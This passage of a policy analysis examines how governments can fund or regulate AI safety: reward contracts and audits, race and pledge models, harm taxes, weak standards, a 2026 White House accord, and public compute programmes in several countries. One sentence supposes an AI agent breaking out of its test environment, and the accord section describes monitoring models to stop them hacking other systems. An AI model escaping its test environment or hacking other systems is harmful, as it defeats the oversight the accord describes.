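In the earlier example, harm per unit sold is 20/x dollars, where x is safety effort. Each unit of effort costs 150 million dollars, and developers bear half the harm. With a sales payment of 25 dollars, each developer buys about 1.4 units of effort, while the efficient level is 2. Repaying the share 1 − φ of safety spending, which is half in this case, raises effort to the efficient level and costs the government 150 million dollars per developer.

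Suppose the government offers a fixed reward for reaching x = 2 and nothing for anything less. Moving from its preferred level, near 1.4, to 2 lowers a developer's profit by only about 27 million dollars, because the extra effort also reduces its own accident costs. A reward just above 27 million is therefore enough, and it costs less than a fifth as much as repayment. But a developer offered 20 million would turn it down and stay near 1.4, whereas a repayment too small to bring it to 2 would still increase safety somewhat.

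A contract of this kind has five steps:

1. The developer promises either an action, such as running a set of tests, or a result, such as a maximum rate of successful attacks.
2. Both sides agree how to measure it before the developer starts work, including which version of the system counts.
3. An auditor checks. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, so the government should do at least one of the two.
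4. The government releases the money or compute in stages and holds back the largest part until the audit is complete. It can put that part in an independent account, so that the developer need not fear a broken promise.
5. A developer that fails honestly can fix the fault and take the test again. One that hid the fault repays what it has received and loses access to later support.

The reward has to be larger when audits are imperfect. If an auditor catches 60 percent of developers that fall short and wrongly fails 10 percent of those that comply, compliance raises the chance of payment from 40 to 90 percent. The reward then must be about $54 million instead of $27 million.

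The fifth step is harder when the reward is compute. A government can't take back computing time that a developer has already used, and the developer may have used it to train a more dangerous system.

### Relabelled research, wasted payments and narrow tests

If a contract repays half of safety spending, a developer that passes off 100 million dollars of ordinary research as safety work collects an extra 50 million. It also has a reason to do more ordinary research, since each additional dollar costs it only 50 cents. The safety subsidy then becomes a general research subsidy, which can raise or lower the risk of disaster in the race model of Jensen and colleagues. Paying for results removes the incentive to mislabel research, because the reward doesn't depend on what the developer spent.

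Governments can also pay for work that developers would have done anyway. In the example, $105 million of the $150 million repays the 1.4 units of effort that the developer would have bought without help. The fixed reward wastes less, but a developer that already meets the target collects it without doing anything new. It is hard to tell what a company would have done otherwise. After the White House obtained voluntary safety pledges from AI companies in 2023, Salesforce reported better adversarial testing and less toxic output from one feature. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* notes that it is unclear whether companies did such work only because of the pledge.

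Rewarding safety work that an auditor can measure may draw effort away from other safety work. If half of the harm in the example comes from faults that appear in standard tests and half from faults that don't, harm per unit is 5/m + 5/u, where m is effort on testable faults and u is effort on the rest. A developer with 1.4 units of effort splits it equally, and harm is 14.3 dollars per unit. If a contract requires m = 1 and the developer can't hire more safety researchers, u falls to 0.4 and harm rises to 17.5 dollars. If it can hire more, it keeps u at 0.7 and harm falls to 12.1 dollars. A narrow test is therefore most dangerous when safety researchers are scarce. An auditor can reduce the problem by choosing some of the tests after the developer has finished its work.

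### Rewards and penalties in a race

A series of models by The Anh Han and co-authors compares rewards with penalties when developers are racing. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes the basic race. In each round, each of two developers either takes safety precautions, which cost money and limit its speed to 1, or skips them and moves at a higher speed, v. The first to finish wins a large prize, and developers that finish together share it. A developer that always skips precautions has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out all its gains. The researchers simulate a population of developers that tend to copy whoever earns more.

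In a short race, the prize is nearly all that matters. Two unsafe developers finish v times as fast as two safe ones but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p. They do better than two safe developers if v(1 − p) is above 1, which means that p is below 1 − 1/v. But an unsafe developer also beats every safe one it meets. Unsafe work therefore spreads through the population until p reaches 1 − 1/(3v). If skipping precautions makes developers 50 percent faster, the results are:

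| Risk of disaster, p | What is best for the developers together | What spreads without regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe, fast work | Unsafe, fast work |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe work | Unsafe, fast work |
| Above 0.78 | Safe work | Safe work |

Regulation can help only in the middle row. In the top row, it slows innovation that is useful in the model. In long races, where income earned during the race matters more than the final prize, safe developers do well without help. Han and colleagues also find conditions in these races under which more risk-taking would raise welfare.

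Welfare in this model includes only the developers' payoffs, so the top row looks better than it should. If a disaster also did harm to outsiders equal to the value of the prize, fast work would be best only when p was below about 0.17.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe developers that can give up some of their own speed to punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, or to reward a safe one by speeding it up. Punishment reduces unsafe work over a wider range of conditions than reward does, and it can work even when the punisher loses as much speed as the rival. In the extreme case, both developers stop, but unsafe developers still become less common throughout the middle row because punishers do well against one another.

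Rewards help only if they add more speed to the recipient than the rewarder gives up. With v = 1.5, rewarders that give up 1.5 units of speed to add 3 to a safe rival's speed can displace unsafe developers once p is above 0.44, instead of 0.78. But developers that work safely and never reward anyone then displace the rewarders, because they receive rewards without giving up any speed to reward others. Once the rewarders have gone, unsafe work can return.

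In the top row, strong punishment that burdens the punisher little suppresses fast work that the developers would be better off doing, while rewards do not. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when the risk is unknown, and that penalties may work better once a regulator knows the risk is high.

Public support would differ from these rewards because a government doesn't race, so it loses no speed by helping and no competitor can displace it. If it made safe developers slightly faster than unsafe ones, which here takes a speed-up of just over 50 percent, a safe developer would win every race against an unsafe one, and cutting corners would no longer be worthwhile at any level of risk. Taxpayers would bear the whole cost, and the government would have to be able to tell which developers were safe.

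### Pledges that developers can refuse

A regulator needs to know whether the risk is high enough to justify a penalty that applies to everyone. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines a possible way around this, in which each developer can offer to commit to safe work before the race. The commitment holds only if both agree. Afterwards, the rival or an outside institution slows down a developer that breaks its commitment. A developer that refused to commit is not punished, however fast it works.

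When the risk is low, developers that refuse the pledge and work fast take over the population, so the penalty no longer suppresses useful innovation. When the risk is moderate, the most successful developers make the pledge, keep it and punish developers that break it. They work safely only with a partner that has also committed, and they skip precautions against a developer that refuses, so refusing brings no advantage. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that penalizing broken pledges avoids the over-regulation that penalizing all unsafe work causes at low risk.

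The mechanism needs a strong penalty, because some developers make the pledge and break it when punishing them is expensive or has little effect. It also gives outsiders little protection, because if one developer refuses to pledge, the other is released from its promise. The simulation has 100 developers that learn by imitation, so it poorly describes a handful of frontier companies.

### Taxes when the developer and the regulator disagree

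A government can tax harm instead of paying for safety. Guerreiro and colleagues study a single developer that chooses how novel a system to build. A more novel system is more useful, but its effects on other people are less certain. The government can tax either the harm that occurs or the harm it expects.

A tax on actual harm and a tax on expected harm both lead to the first best if everyone agrees about the risks and the developer can always pay. The tax on actual harm fails when the developer's losses are limited. Suppose a system would earn 70 million dollars but has a 20 percent chance of doing 400 million dollars of harm. The expected harm is 80 million, so the developer shouldn't release it. But if the tax can't exceed the developer's revenue, the developer expects to pay only 20 percent of 70 million, or 14 million, and releases the system. A tax on expected harm would take the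 whole 70 million in advance, leaving no profit.

Disagreement causes a different problem. Imagine a system worth 100 million dollars to its users, from which the regulator expects 120 million dollars of harm and the developer expects 60 million. A developer that has to pay for actual harm expects to come out 40 million ahead and releases it. The government could correct for this by charging twice the actual harm, but only if it knew what the developer believed. Developers would pretend to be pessimistic to get a lower rate. (The correction printed in the paper covers the gap in beliefs for only one of the people harmed, so it would be far too small.)

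A tax based on the regulator's own estimate would stop this release, but it would not correct the developer's earlier decision about what to build. An optimistic developer expects later evidence to lower the regulator's estimate, and therefore the tax, so it builds something more novel than the regulator would like. The tax would also be hard to enforce, because developers would owe large sums for harm that might never happen.

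Guerreiro and colleagues therefore prefer to test the system on a small group of users, then approve or withdraw it. In the 70-million-dollar example, a trial that revealed the truth would lead to approval 80 percent of the time, for an expected gain of 56 million dollars. Immediate release has an expected loss of 10 million dollars, and a ban has no gain or loss. With a trial, the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes or how much it could pay.

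Trials can also justify more novel systems. In the paper's numerical example, the best level of novelty is 0.16 if society has to release the system to everyone at once and 10.7 if it can run a trial first. An unregulated developer chooses 0.6.

Required trials matter most for moderately uncertain systems. Developers in the model suffer from any harm as much as anyone else, so they test the most uncertain systems voluntarily. But they release moderately uncertain systems immediately, when a planner would test them first. A ban on only the riskiest systems would miss these cases.

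Even with a trial, the developer tends to choose more than the socially ideal level of novelty, because it doesn't bear most of the harm that remains after approval. The regulator could threaten to reject anything above that level, but the developer knows that once a useful system exists, the regulator would do better to approve it. The model also assumes that the regulator can undo a release, which is reasonable for a chatbot on a company's own servers, but not for published weights or for an AI agent that breaks out of its test environment.

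### When a weak standard lowers safety

A government can require a minimum level of safety. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari show that such a rule can make products less safe if it covers only the last firm in the development chain.

In the simplest model, a provider brings a system to safety level g at a cost of g², and a specialist then raises the level to x at a cost of (x − g)². Revenue equals x, so safer products earn more, and the two firms share it in proportions fixed in advance. With an equal split and no regulation, the provider chooses g = 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, which brings safety to 0.50. Each firm earns 0.1875 after costs.

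Now the government requires the specialist, but not the provider, to reach 0.40, a level the product already exceeds. The rule can still do harm, because the provider can now do nothing and leave the specialist to reach 0.40 alone.

| | No standard | Specialist must reach 0.40 | Provider must reach 0.50 and specialist 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's contribution | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Final safety | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1 |
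| Provider's profit | 0.1875 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.1875 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, any standard between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety. A standard above 0.50 raises it, and one below 0.375 changes nothing because the provider would lose more revenue than it saved. In the paper's own example, where the firms negotiate the split, a standard of 0.49 lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.49.

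In the last column, both firms earn more than they did without regulation. The law makes this possible by making their promises to each other credible. A verbal agreement would not be enough, because once the provider had reached 0.50, the specialist would do best to stop at 0.75.

Rewards can backfire in the same way. If the government paid the specialist 0.03 for reaching a safety level of 0.40, the specialist would reach it even without the provider's help, so the provider would withdraw its help. The reward would then lower safety from 0.50 to 0.40. A reward aimed at one firm in a chain should therefore require more safety than the chain already achieves, or come with a condition on the other firm.

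Tsoy finds no such effect and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simple cost function and its lack of explicit competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargaining probably matters. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests first and negotiates its fee afterwards, so a provider that cuts its safety work can't charge as much for its model. If revenue shares are fixed in advance, the provider keeps its share whatever it contributes. In Tsoy's model, a standard for deployed products changes nothing if firms already meet it, and a stricter one never reduces the provider's investment. Governments would need to know how AI firms write their contracts before dismissing the danger.

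### Choosing between the instruments

| Instrument | What the government has to know | Public cost | Effect on entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for proven safety | The right level of safety and whether the developer reached it | Rewards, audits and the cost of raising the money | Attracts developers |
| Tax on expected harm | The likely harm from each system before release | Brings in revenue | Discourages developers, especially those with novel systems |
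| Liability for actual harm | What harm occurred and who caused it | Mostly the cost of courts | Favours firms with little to lose |
| Minimum standard | The right level of safety and whether the developer reached it | Audits | Discourages small developers, which spread the cost over fewer sales |
| Trial and approval | What the trial shows about wider use | Expert staff and computing power | Delays newcomers |

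A reward and a standard require the same information but differ in who pays. A fine of just over 27 million dollars for missing x = 2 would have the same effect on effort as the reward. If audits are perfect, rewarding both developers costs taxpayers 54 million dollars, plus about 11 million if raising each dollar wastes 20 cents. Under a standard, each developer loses about 27 million dollars instead. Full liability for the harm to outsiders would cost each developer 150 million dollars at the efficient outcome, unless the government raised the sales payment to compensate.

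These sums affect whether new firms enter the market, which can lower prices but can also make a race more dangerous. Guerreiro and colleagues also describe a model by Callander and Li in which competition makes it harder for a regulator to get reliable information. In the model, established firms profit from existing products, so they want only innovations that improve on those products, while newcomers push for approval whenever approval benefits them.

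Liability is probably the best starting point for ordinary accidents that courts can trace, since it requires no forecast and little public money. It is weakest for rare disasters whose damage would exceed any company's assets. Standards and trials suit those better, and rewards can bring in developers that the law can't reach or pay for safety above the minimum.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevents the models from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that these controls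 work, and so does an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The administration met the signatories on 3 December and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
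| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim for the board committee to have met to review compliance |

The announced terms do not tie money, compute or government contracts to meeting these dates, and they set no penalty for missing them. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the agreement is not legally enforceable, though its text leaves room for later laws. Trump called it "morally binding". The law firm briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) contrasts this light approach with a June order that set up voluntary government scrutiny of frontier models before release.

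As a contract, the Accord contains little beyond a promise and a provision for checking it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor and no single testing method. The companies hire their own auditors and will meet to write the standards. In the pledge model of Han and colleagues, commitments work because developers who break them lose speed. Under the Accord, a company that broke its word would lose at most some of its reputation. The leaders of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the White House meeting without signing.

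The 2023 pledges had the same weakness. When FedScoop asked 16 signatories in late 2024 whether they would keep their promises under a new president, only some said they would. A government that wanted to make its support conditional on the Accord could pay for the external audits and choose the auditors, then release compute or contracts only to companies that passed.

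## Government compute and deployment programmes in practice

Governments already provide a good deal of compute, mostly to universities, public bodies and smaller firms, but without the safety tests that the contracts above would require. Under the published rules of the American, British, European and Indian programmes, applicants must submit research plans or comply with the law, but they don't have to meet a measured level of safety. Compute is usually measured in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does most AI computing.

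| Programme | Budget or capacity | Who can use it | How it lowers the price | Safety condition | Decision it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource | Over 800 projects since 2024; 35 million dollars over five years for its operations centre | Researchers, educators, public bodies, start-ups and small firms | Awards of computing time, usually for a year | None on the finished system; the first call favoured safety research | How much research to do |
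| Britain's AI Research Resource | Part of up to £2 billion for public compute by 2030 | Scientists, public bodies, start-ups and small firms | Free within a quota | Reviewers score plans for responsible research in the largest call | How much research to do before selling |
| EU AI factories | 19 factories and 13 smaller "antennas" | Start-ups and small firms | Free support | EU law | How much research to do before selling |
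| EU AI gigafactories | Up to seven sites and €10 billion of public money | Companies, researchers and public bodies | Governments buy computing time in advance | EU law | How much capacity to build |
| IndiaAI compute scheme | 45.6 billion rupees | Start-ups, small firms, researchers and public bodies | Suppliers bid, then the state pays part of the bill | Legal compliance and plans to reduce bias, for model builders | How much compute to buy |
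| Chinese city subsidies | 100 million yuan a year in Beijing | In Beijing, firms that offer large-model services | The city pays part of the compute bill | None mentioned by Qian and colleagues | How much compute to buy |
| US state tax relief | Differs by state | Firms that build data centres | No sales tax on equipment | Usually investment or jobs, not AI safety | How much to build, and where |
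| US defence contracts of 2025 | Up to 200 million dollars per developer | Four frontier developers | Guaranteed customer | Set in each contract | What to develop and deploy |

### Free compute in the United States and Britain

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024 under the US National Science Foundation (NSF). It gives researchers access to computing time, data and models from federal agencies and private partners. According to NSF, the pilot had more than 25 private partners, including major technology companies, so the largest firms take part mainly as suppliers. ALCF's *NAIRR Program* lists start-ups among the eligible applicants, alongside universities, non-profits and government agencies.

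The programme is becoming permanent. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run its operations centre, and that the 35 million dollars will pay for coordination, a national portal and user support. NAIRR's goals include AI interpretability, security and trust. The NAIRR Pilot's instructions for its first call emphasised projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. This emphasis rewards applicants for studying safety but does not require everyone who gets compute to build safe systems.

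Britain owns two AI supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Isambard-AI, the larger, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. The government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* (2026) puts its investment in the two machines at about £350 million by 2030. A further £1 billion is meant to expand capacity twentyfold. Dawn has since had a £36 million upgrade and been renamed Zenith, and its makers claim six times the performance, according to National Technology News' *University of Cambridge launches new supercomputer initiative with AMD and Dell*. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the total for public compute at £2 billion.

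Applicants choose a route based on how much compute they need. First-time users can get up to 10,000 GPU-hours and small firms up to 20,000, both for three months. The *AI open access call* (2026), which closed in July, offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours per project from a pool of 8 million. Start-ups that the government considers strategically important can get up to a million through its Sovereign AI programme. IT Brief UK's *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* (2026) reports that one of them, Cosine, received 500,000 GPU-hours to train a coding model, and that the programme's venture arm secured an option to invest in the firm's next funding round.

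Firms on the ordinary routes get the compute free, but to qualify they must spend their own money on the project. British subsidy rules cap the compute at a share of the project's total cost, and UKRI's *AIRR Rapid Access route* (2025) sets the cap at 45 percent for a small firm doing experimental development. A firm that wants compute worth £450,000 must therefore put in £550,000 itself. The cap rises to 70 percent for feasibility studies and industrial research, which are further from market, so the same compute requires only about £193,000.

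None of these routes requires the developer to prove that its finished system is safe. In the open access call, responsible research is one of four assessment criteria. The government also offered about 20 small firms cloud credits worth up to £400,000 each. The *Cloud access call* (2026) scored applicants on national benefit, likely impact, ability to deliver the project safely, and additionality (the difference the support would make). The last criterion guards against paying for work that would have happened anyway, but it relies on the applicant's own account.

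### What the Indian discount is worth

Under India's scheme, cloud companies bid to supply each type of chip. The lowest bid sets the price, and other suppliers can join if they match it. The state then pays part of the bill for approved users, up to 40 percent according to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), a release from the electronics ministry. The release also lists a winning bid of 140 rupees an hour for one version of Nvidia's H100 chip, against a market price of 456 rupees.

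By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects for a total of 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That is about 39,300 hours per project, or roughly 54 chips running for a month. If an average project used only H100s at those prices, its bill would be:

| | Rupees per GPU-hour | Project's compute bill (million rupees) |
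|---|---|---|
| Listed market price | 456 | 17.9 |
| Lowest bid | 140 | 5.5 |
| After the state pays 40 percent | 84 | 3.3 |

The project saves 14.6 million rupees against the listed price, but the state pays only 2.2 million, or 15 percent, of that. The rest comes from the low bid. The saving is probably smaller in practice, because few large buyers pay list prices and some of the list prices in the release are hard to believe. For example, an eight-chip H100 server is listed at nearly three times as much per chip as a single H100 of the same type.

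Average prices across all chips suggest a similar subsidy. Users pay about 65 rupees an hour, according to PIB's *Democratising AI in India* (2026), an official briefing, while Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) gives an average winning bid of about 115 rupees. The user price is 43 percent lower than the bid.

Firms that build foundation models get better terms. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that the state pays their entire compute bill, so they have no financial reason to economise on compute. In return, the government may take shares. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that it is set to acquire 1 to 2 percent of the company, a stake that would be worth 15 to 30 million dollars at Sarvam's valuation of 1.5 billion. A stake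 recovers some public money if the firm succeeds, and it also gives the government a small financial interest in a company whose safety it may have to judge.

Applicants for this support had to address data protection, information technology law and bias, and MeitY planned to release grants and compute credits as recipients reached milestones. The safety contract described earlier also includes staged payment, but MeitY's milestones concern the development schedule. India funds safety research separately, and the first eight projects include a method for making models forget selected data and a toolkit for auditing algorithms.

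### Who carries the risk of idle chips

Cheap compute has not filled India's machines. A senior official told Business Standard that there was not enough uptake, and the government plans to let suppliers sell spare capacity abroad at higher, commercial rates. The 9.3 million approved hours are less than 3 percent of what the 38,231 chips counted in *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026) could supply in a single year. (The true share may be higher, since the government reports its foundation-model projects separately and their hours may not be in the total.)

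Price is only one of the obstacles. In *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026), a consultant complains that leases are limited to seven days, which makes longer training runs risky, and a research director says that many of the available chips are better suited to running models than to training frontier ones. The director would give researchers working on safety or Indian languages a basic allocation with very little paperwork. That would be one of the simplest ways to connect the scheme to safety.

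To reassure suppliers, the government has promised to buy five years of computing time in the latest round, which covers 10,000 new chips. An official gave 57 and 168 rupees an hour as example prices for two types of chip. If the state bought every hour, it would pay 25 billion rupees at the lower price and 74 billion at the higher one. The scheme's total compute budget is 45.6 billion rupees, according to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026). The guarantee turns a subsidy for users into one for capacity, and taxpayers lose money if the chips stand idle.

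The EU has chosen the same approach for its gigafactories. Consortia will build and run the sites, and the EU will join 18 member states in buying computing time on them. It hopes that up to €10 billion of public money will attract at least €20 billion of private investment. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that the EU's own contribution can reach €500 million per site in one category and €1 billion in the other, and that the Commission expects to choose the winners in early 2027. Until then, small firms have to rely on the AI factories, which offer free help, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call* (2026).

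Bidders doubt that the EU will provide all the money it has promised for AI factories. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relies on unnamed participants, says that only €1 billion of the €5 billion due from the EU is available now. The rest depends on a budget for 2028 to 2034 that politicians have not agreed on, and the firm commitments cover only the first phase of construction. Because of this commitment problem, described earlier, a cautious consortium would plan for only a fifth of the EU money. The same participants say that few companies want to rent computers to train their own models.

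Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* quotes the aim of developing technologies that comply with EU standards on "data protection, safety, security, and ethics". Legal compliance is a weak condition for a subsidy because users must obey the law anyway.

Several Chinese cities pay part of firms' compute bills, so their subsidies work like the Indian discount. Beijing commits 100 million yuan a year, and Qian and colleagues name Shenzhen, Shanghai and Chengdu among the cities with similar programmes.

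### Tax relief, land, power and purchasing

Support for data centres is less visible than a compute grant but more likely to reach the leading developers. Many US states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. An exemption from a 6 percent tax saves $60 million on every $1 billion of servers, which is more than NAIRR's operations centre will receive in five years. The saving grows with the size of the data centre, so the biggest builders gain most. When a developer rents a data centre, the owner gets the exemption and may pass on only part of the saving.

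Governments can also provide land and power. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy selected four of its own sites for private AI data centres and the energy projects to supply them. Such a site saves time as well as money for a developer waiting for a grid connection. That may also make the developer's rivals hurry, as in the race models.

Government purchasing supports deployment and pays frontier developers directly. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to 200 million dollars. In Gan's model, guaranteed contracts for every lab make a race safer. The Defense Department's contracts match those in the model only loosely, because the government decides how much of the 200 million to spend.

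A purchase is a subsidy only to the extent that the government pays more, or buys more, than it would for its own needs. Britain's Sovereign AI programme has a scheme that buys research and development from companies, which comes closer to a subsidy. India has used competitions to find AI products for its public sector and had deployed 20 of them by August 2026.

### Public support beside private spending

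These sums are small next to what large technology companies spend. The whole IndiaAI Mission, including skills and data, has a five-year budget of 104 billion rupees, a little over 1 billion dollars. PIB mentions two private projects in India, a 15-billion-dollar Google hub in Visakhapatnam and an 8.3-billion-dollar Amazon data centre in Maharashtra. The Google hub would cost more than the entire public contribution to Europe's gigafactories. Qian and colleagues cite a report that Google would commit over 100 billion dollars to its position in foundation models.

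The gap is as wide for a single recipient. Britain's largest open-access award, 1.4 million hours, is worth 3 to 7 million dollars at two to five dollars an hour, roughly the range of market prices that the Indian figures imply. Training a model on the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost an estimated 100 million dollars or more.

Even if a frontier developer received such an award, its behaviour would probably change little. A firm that already buys far more than 1.4 million hours would use the free hours and buy that many fewer. It would still pay the same price for each additional hour, so the award would work like a lump sum of cash. For a university team that could not otherwise afford a large experiment, the same award can determine whether the research happens.

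So these programmes barely affect the current frontier race. They could affect it by bringing in competitors, which is partly their purpose. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) lists frontier models among the things its applicants want to build. It reports over 200 applications in three months, requesting more than 67 million GPU-hours, or about 17 months of Isambard-AI's full capacity. This overstates demand, because applicants ask for more compute when it is free than they would buy. Conversely, India's idle chips may understate how much compute researchers would use on better terms. In the race models, a new developer adds danger only if it comes close enough to the leaders to make them hurry, and grants of this size won't achieve that alone.

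These programmes are more likely to benefit safety indirectly, by giving outside researchers enough compute to test safety methods and publish the results. Private firms have little reason to fund this shared work.

### What evaluations can show

Official accounts mostly cover what the programmes have handed out. India reports chips, projects and 62 prototypes, and NSF reports projects and partners. Neither announcement includes estimates of the effect on AI prices, the number of firms that enter the market or safety work. India's list of recipients is only limited evidence about entry. In March 2026, government bodies had 78 of the 190 projects, start-ups and small firms had 46, and early-stage start-ups had another 30.

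Britain has gone further and commissioned an outside evaluation of its programme, which was then a £250 million project, according to Stotles' *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource*. Its allocation rules could also produce unusually good evidence of what the compute itself achieved, by allowing comparisons between winners and losers of the same quality. The open access call distributes some awards partly at random among applications that pass expert review, and the cloud call provides for a ballot if too many firms qualify. Both winners and losers in the cloud call are expected to answer surveys.

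A ballot of this kind could show whether free compute helps a firm survive or finish a product. It would provide little evidence about prices, which depend on the whole market. It could also measure safety work if the surveys covered it, but the topics announced so far are progress, outcomes, value and the experience of using the service.

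## Where the demand and cost assumptions fail for frontier AI

Most of the calculations so far assume a simple market, in which every unit costs the same to provide, customers look mainly at the price, and harm rises with sales. In Tsoy's model, a standard version, running costs and accidents both grow in proportion to the number of tokens. None of these assumptions fully holds for the frontier companies of late 2026, and several conclusions change as a result.

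### Paying for training before the first sale

The assumption of a constant cost per unit fits frontier AI poorly because developers spend most of their money before they sell anything. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Over the same period, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. The Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle cost about 35 billion dollars. CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models* puts Anthropic's obligations up to 2045 at nearly 901 billion dollars, or about eleven years of revenue at its October rate.

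Fixed costs of this kind can make the textbook subsidy harmful. Suppose each developer in the invented market without accidents must spend 600 million dollars a month on training to stay in business. A single developer earns 900 million a month before training costs, but two would earn only 400 million each, so without support only one can survive. The 30-dollar subsidy that was right for two developers raises the earnings of each to 900 million, so a second developer enters and spends another 600 million a month on training.

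| Subsidy per unit (dollars) | Developers in the market | Sales (millions) | Welfare after training costs (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30 | 750 |
| 13 | 1 | 36.5 | 924 |
| 30 | 2 | 60 | 600 |

The 13-dollar subsidy does better because it expands one developer's sales without attracting another developer. These figures leave out what customers gain from having a choice. But once two developers have trained their models, the training money is already spent, and 30 dollars is the right subsidy again. The government will therefore be tempted to pay more after training than it should have promised before it, and developers will expect this when they decide whether to train the next generation of models.

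Falling running costs cause a different problem. The rule s = bq gives a larger subsidy when the unit cost falls, because efficient sales rise. If the unit cost fell from 40 dollars to 4, the right subsidy would rise from 30 dollars to 48, twelve times the new unit cost. A developer could then profit from the subsidy alone by running its model for a friendly company that had no use for it.

Even an unchanged subsidy of 30 dollars would soon create this opportunity. If the whole 40 dollars were running cost and fell ninefold a year, the slowest of Epoch AI's rates, it would drop below 30 dollars in about seven weeks. In practice, customers move to newer and more expensive models, so the average cost falls more slowly. Any payment per token or per query would still need auditors to check that the buyers were real.

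### Who keeps a compute subsidy when chips are scarce

In the race model of Jensen and colleagues, a government can simply lower the price of compute. That works if suppliers can produce as much as developers want at the going price. If they can't, the extra demand raises the price and part of the subsidy goes to the suppliers.

How much they keep depends on the elasticity of demand and on the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage by which production rises when the price rises by 1 percent. For a small subsidy, suppliers keep the share

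demand elasticity / (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

With a demand elasticity of 1 and a supply elasticity of 0.25, suppliers receive 1/1.25, or 80 percent, of the subsidy through higher prices. Suppose developers spend 100 billion dollars a year on compute and the government pays 10 percent of the bill. The market price rises by about 8 percent, and developers pay about 2 percent less per unit of compute and use about 2 percent more. The government spends roughly 10 billion dollars to add 2 billion dollars' worth of compute.

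The race model implies a demand elasticity of 1 at its dividing line, τ = α/γ, where each developer spends a fixed sum on compute whatever the price. The supply elasticity of 0.25 is an assumption, and it greatly raises the cost of the subsidy in the earlier examples where developers paid half price. At half the old price, developers would want twice as much compute, and the market price would have to rise to 16 times its old level for production to double. The government would then pay 31 times what developers had spent on compute before the subsidy.

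Recent evidence suggests that the supply of AI computing capacity is tight. According to Epoch AI, additions to the world's capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. This doesn't measure elasticity, since production can grow quickly and still respond little to a higher price, and the latest figures may reflect a lull between chip generations. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports the International Energy Agency's view that delayed grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are holding back growth. Money is becoming a limit too, since the capital spending of five big technology companies was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

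Supply becomes more elastic over several years because manufacturers can build factories and utilities can build power lines. At an elasticity of 4, suppliers would keep only 20 percent of the subsidy. A discount announced for one year therefore goes mostly to those who already have chips and electricity, while one that suppliers expect to last may add capacity. Governments can also increase supply directly. If faster grid connections made 10 percent more compute available at every price, use would rise by 8 percent in the example, four times the increase from the 10 percent discount.

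A subsidy for one developer works differently because the recipient can outbid the others. Take a developer that buys a fifth of all compute and receives a 10 percent discount:

| | Change |
|---|---|
| Market price of compute | +1.6% |
| Price the supported developer pays | −8.4% |
| Compute the supported developer uses | +8.4% |
| Compute everyone else uses | −1.6% |
| Total compute | +0.4% |

The recipient keeps most of the discount, but about three quarters of its extra compute would otherwise have gone to other users. These include rival developers, as well as universities and safety researchers that other public programmes are meant to help.

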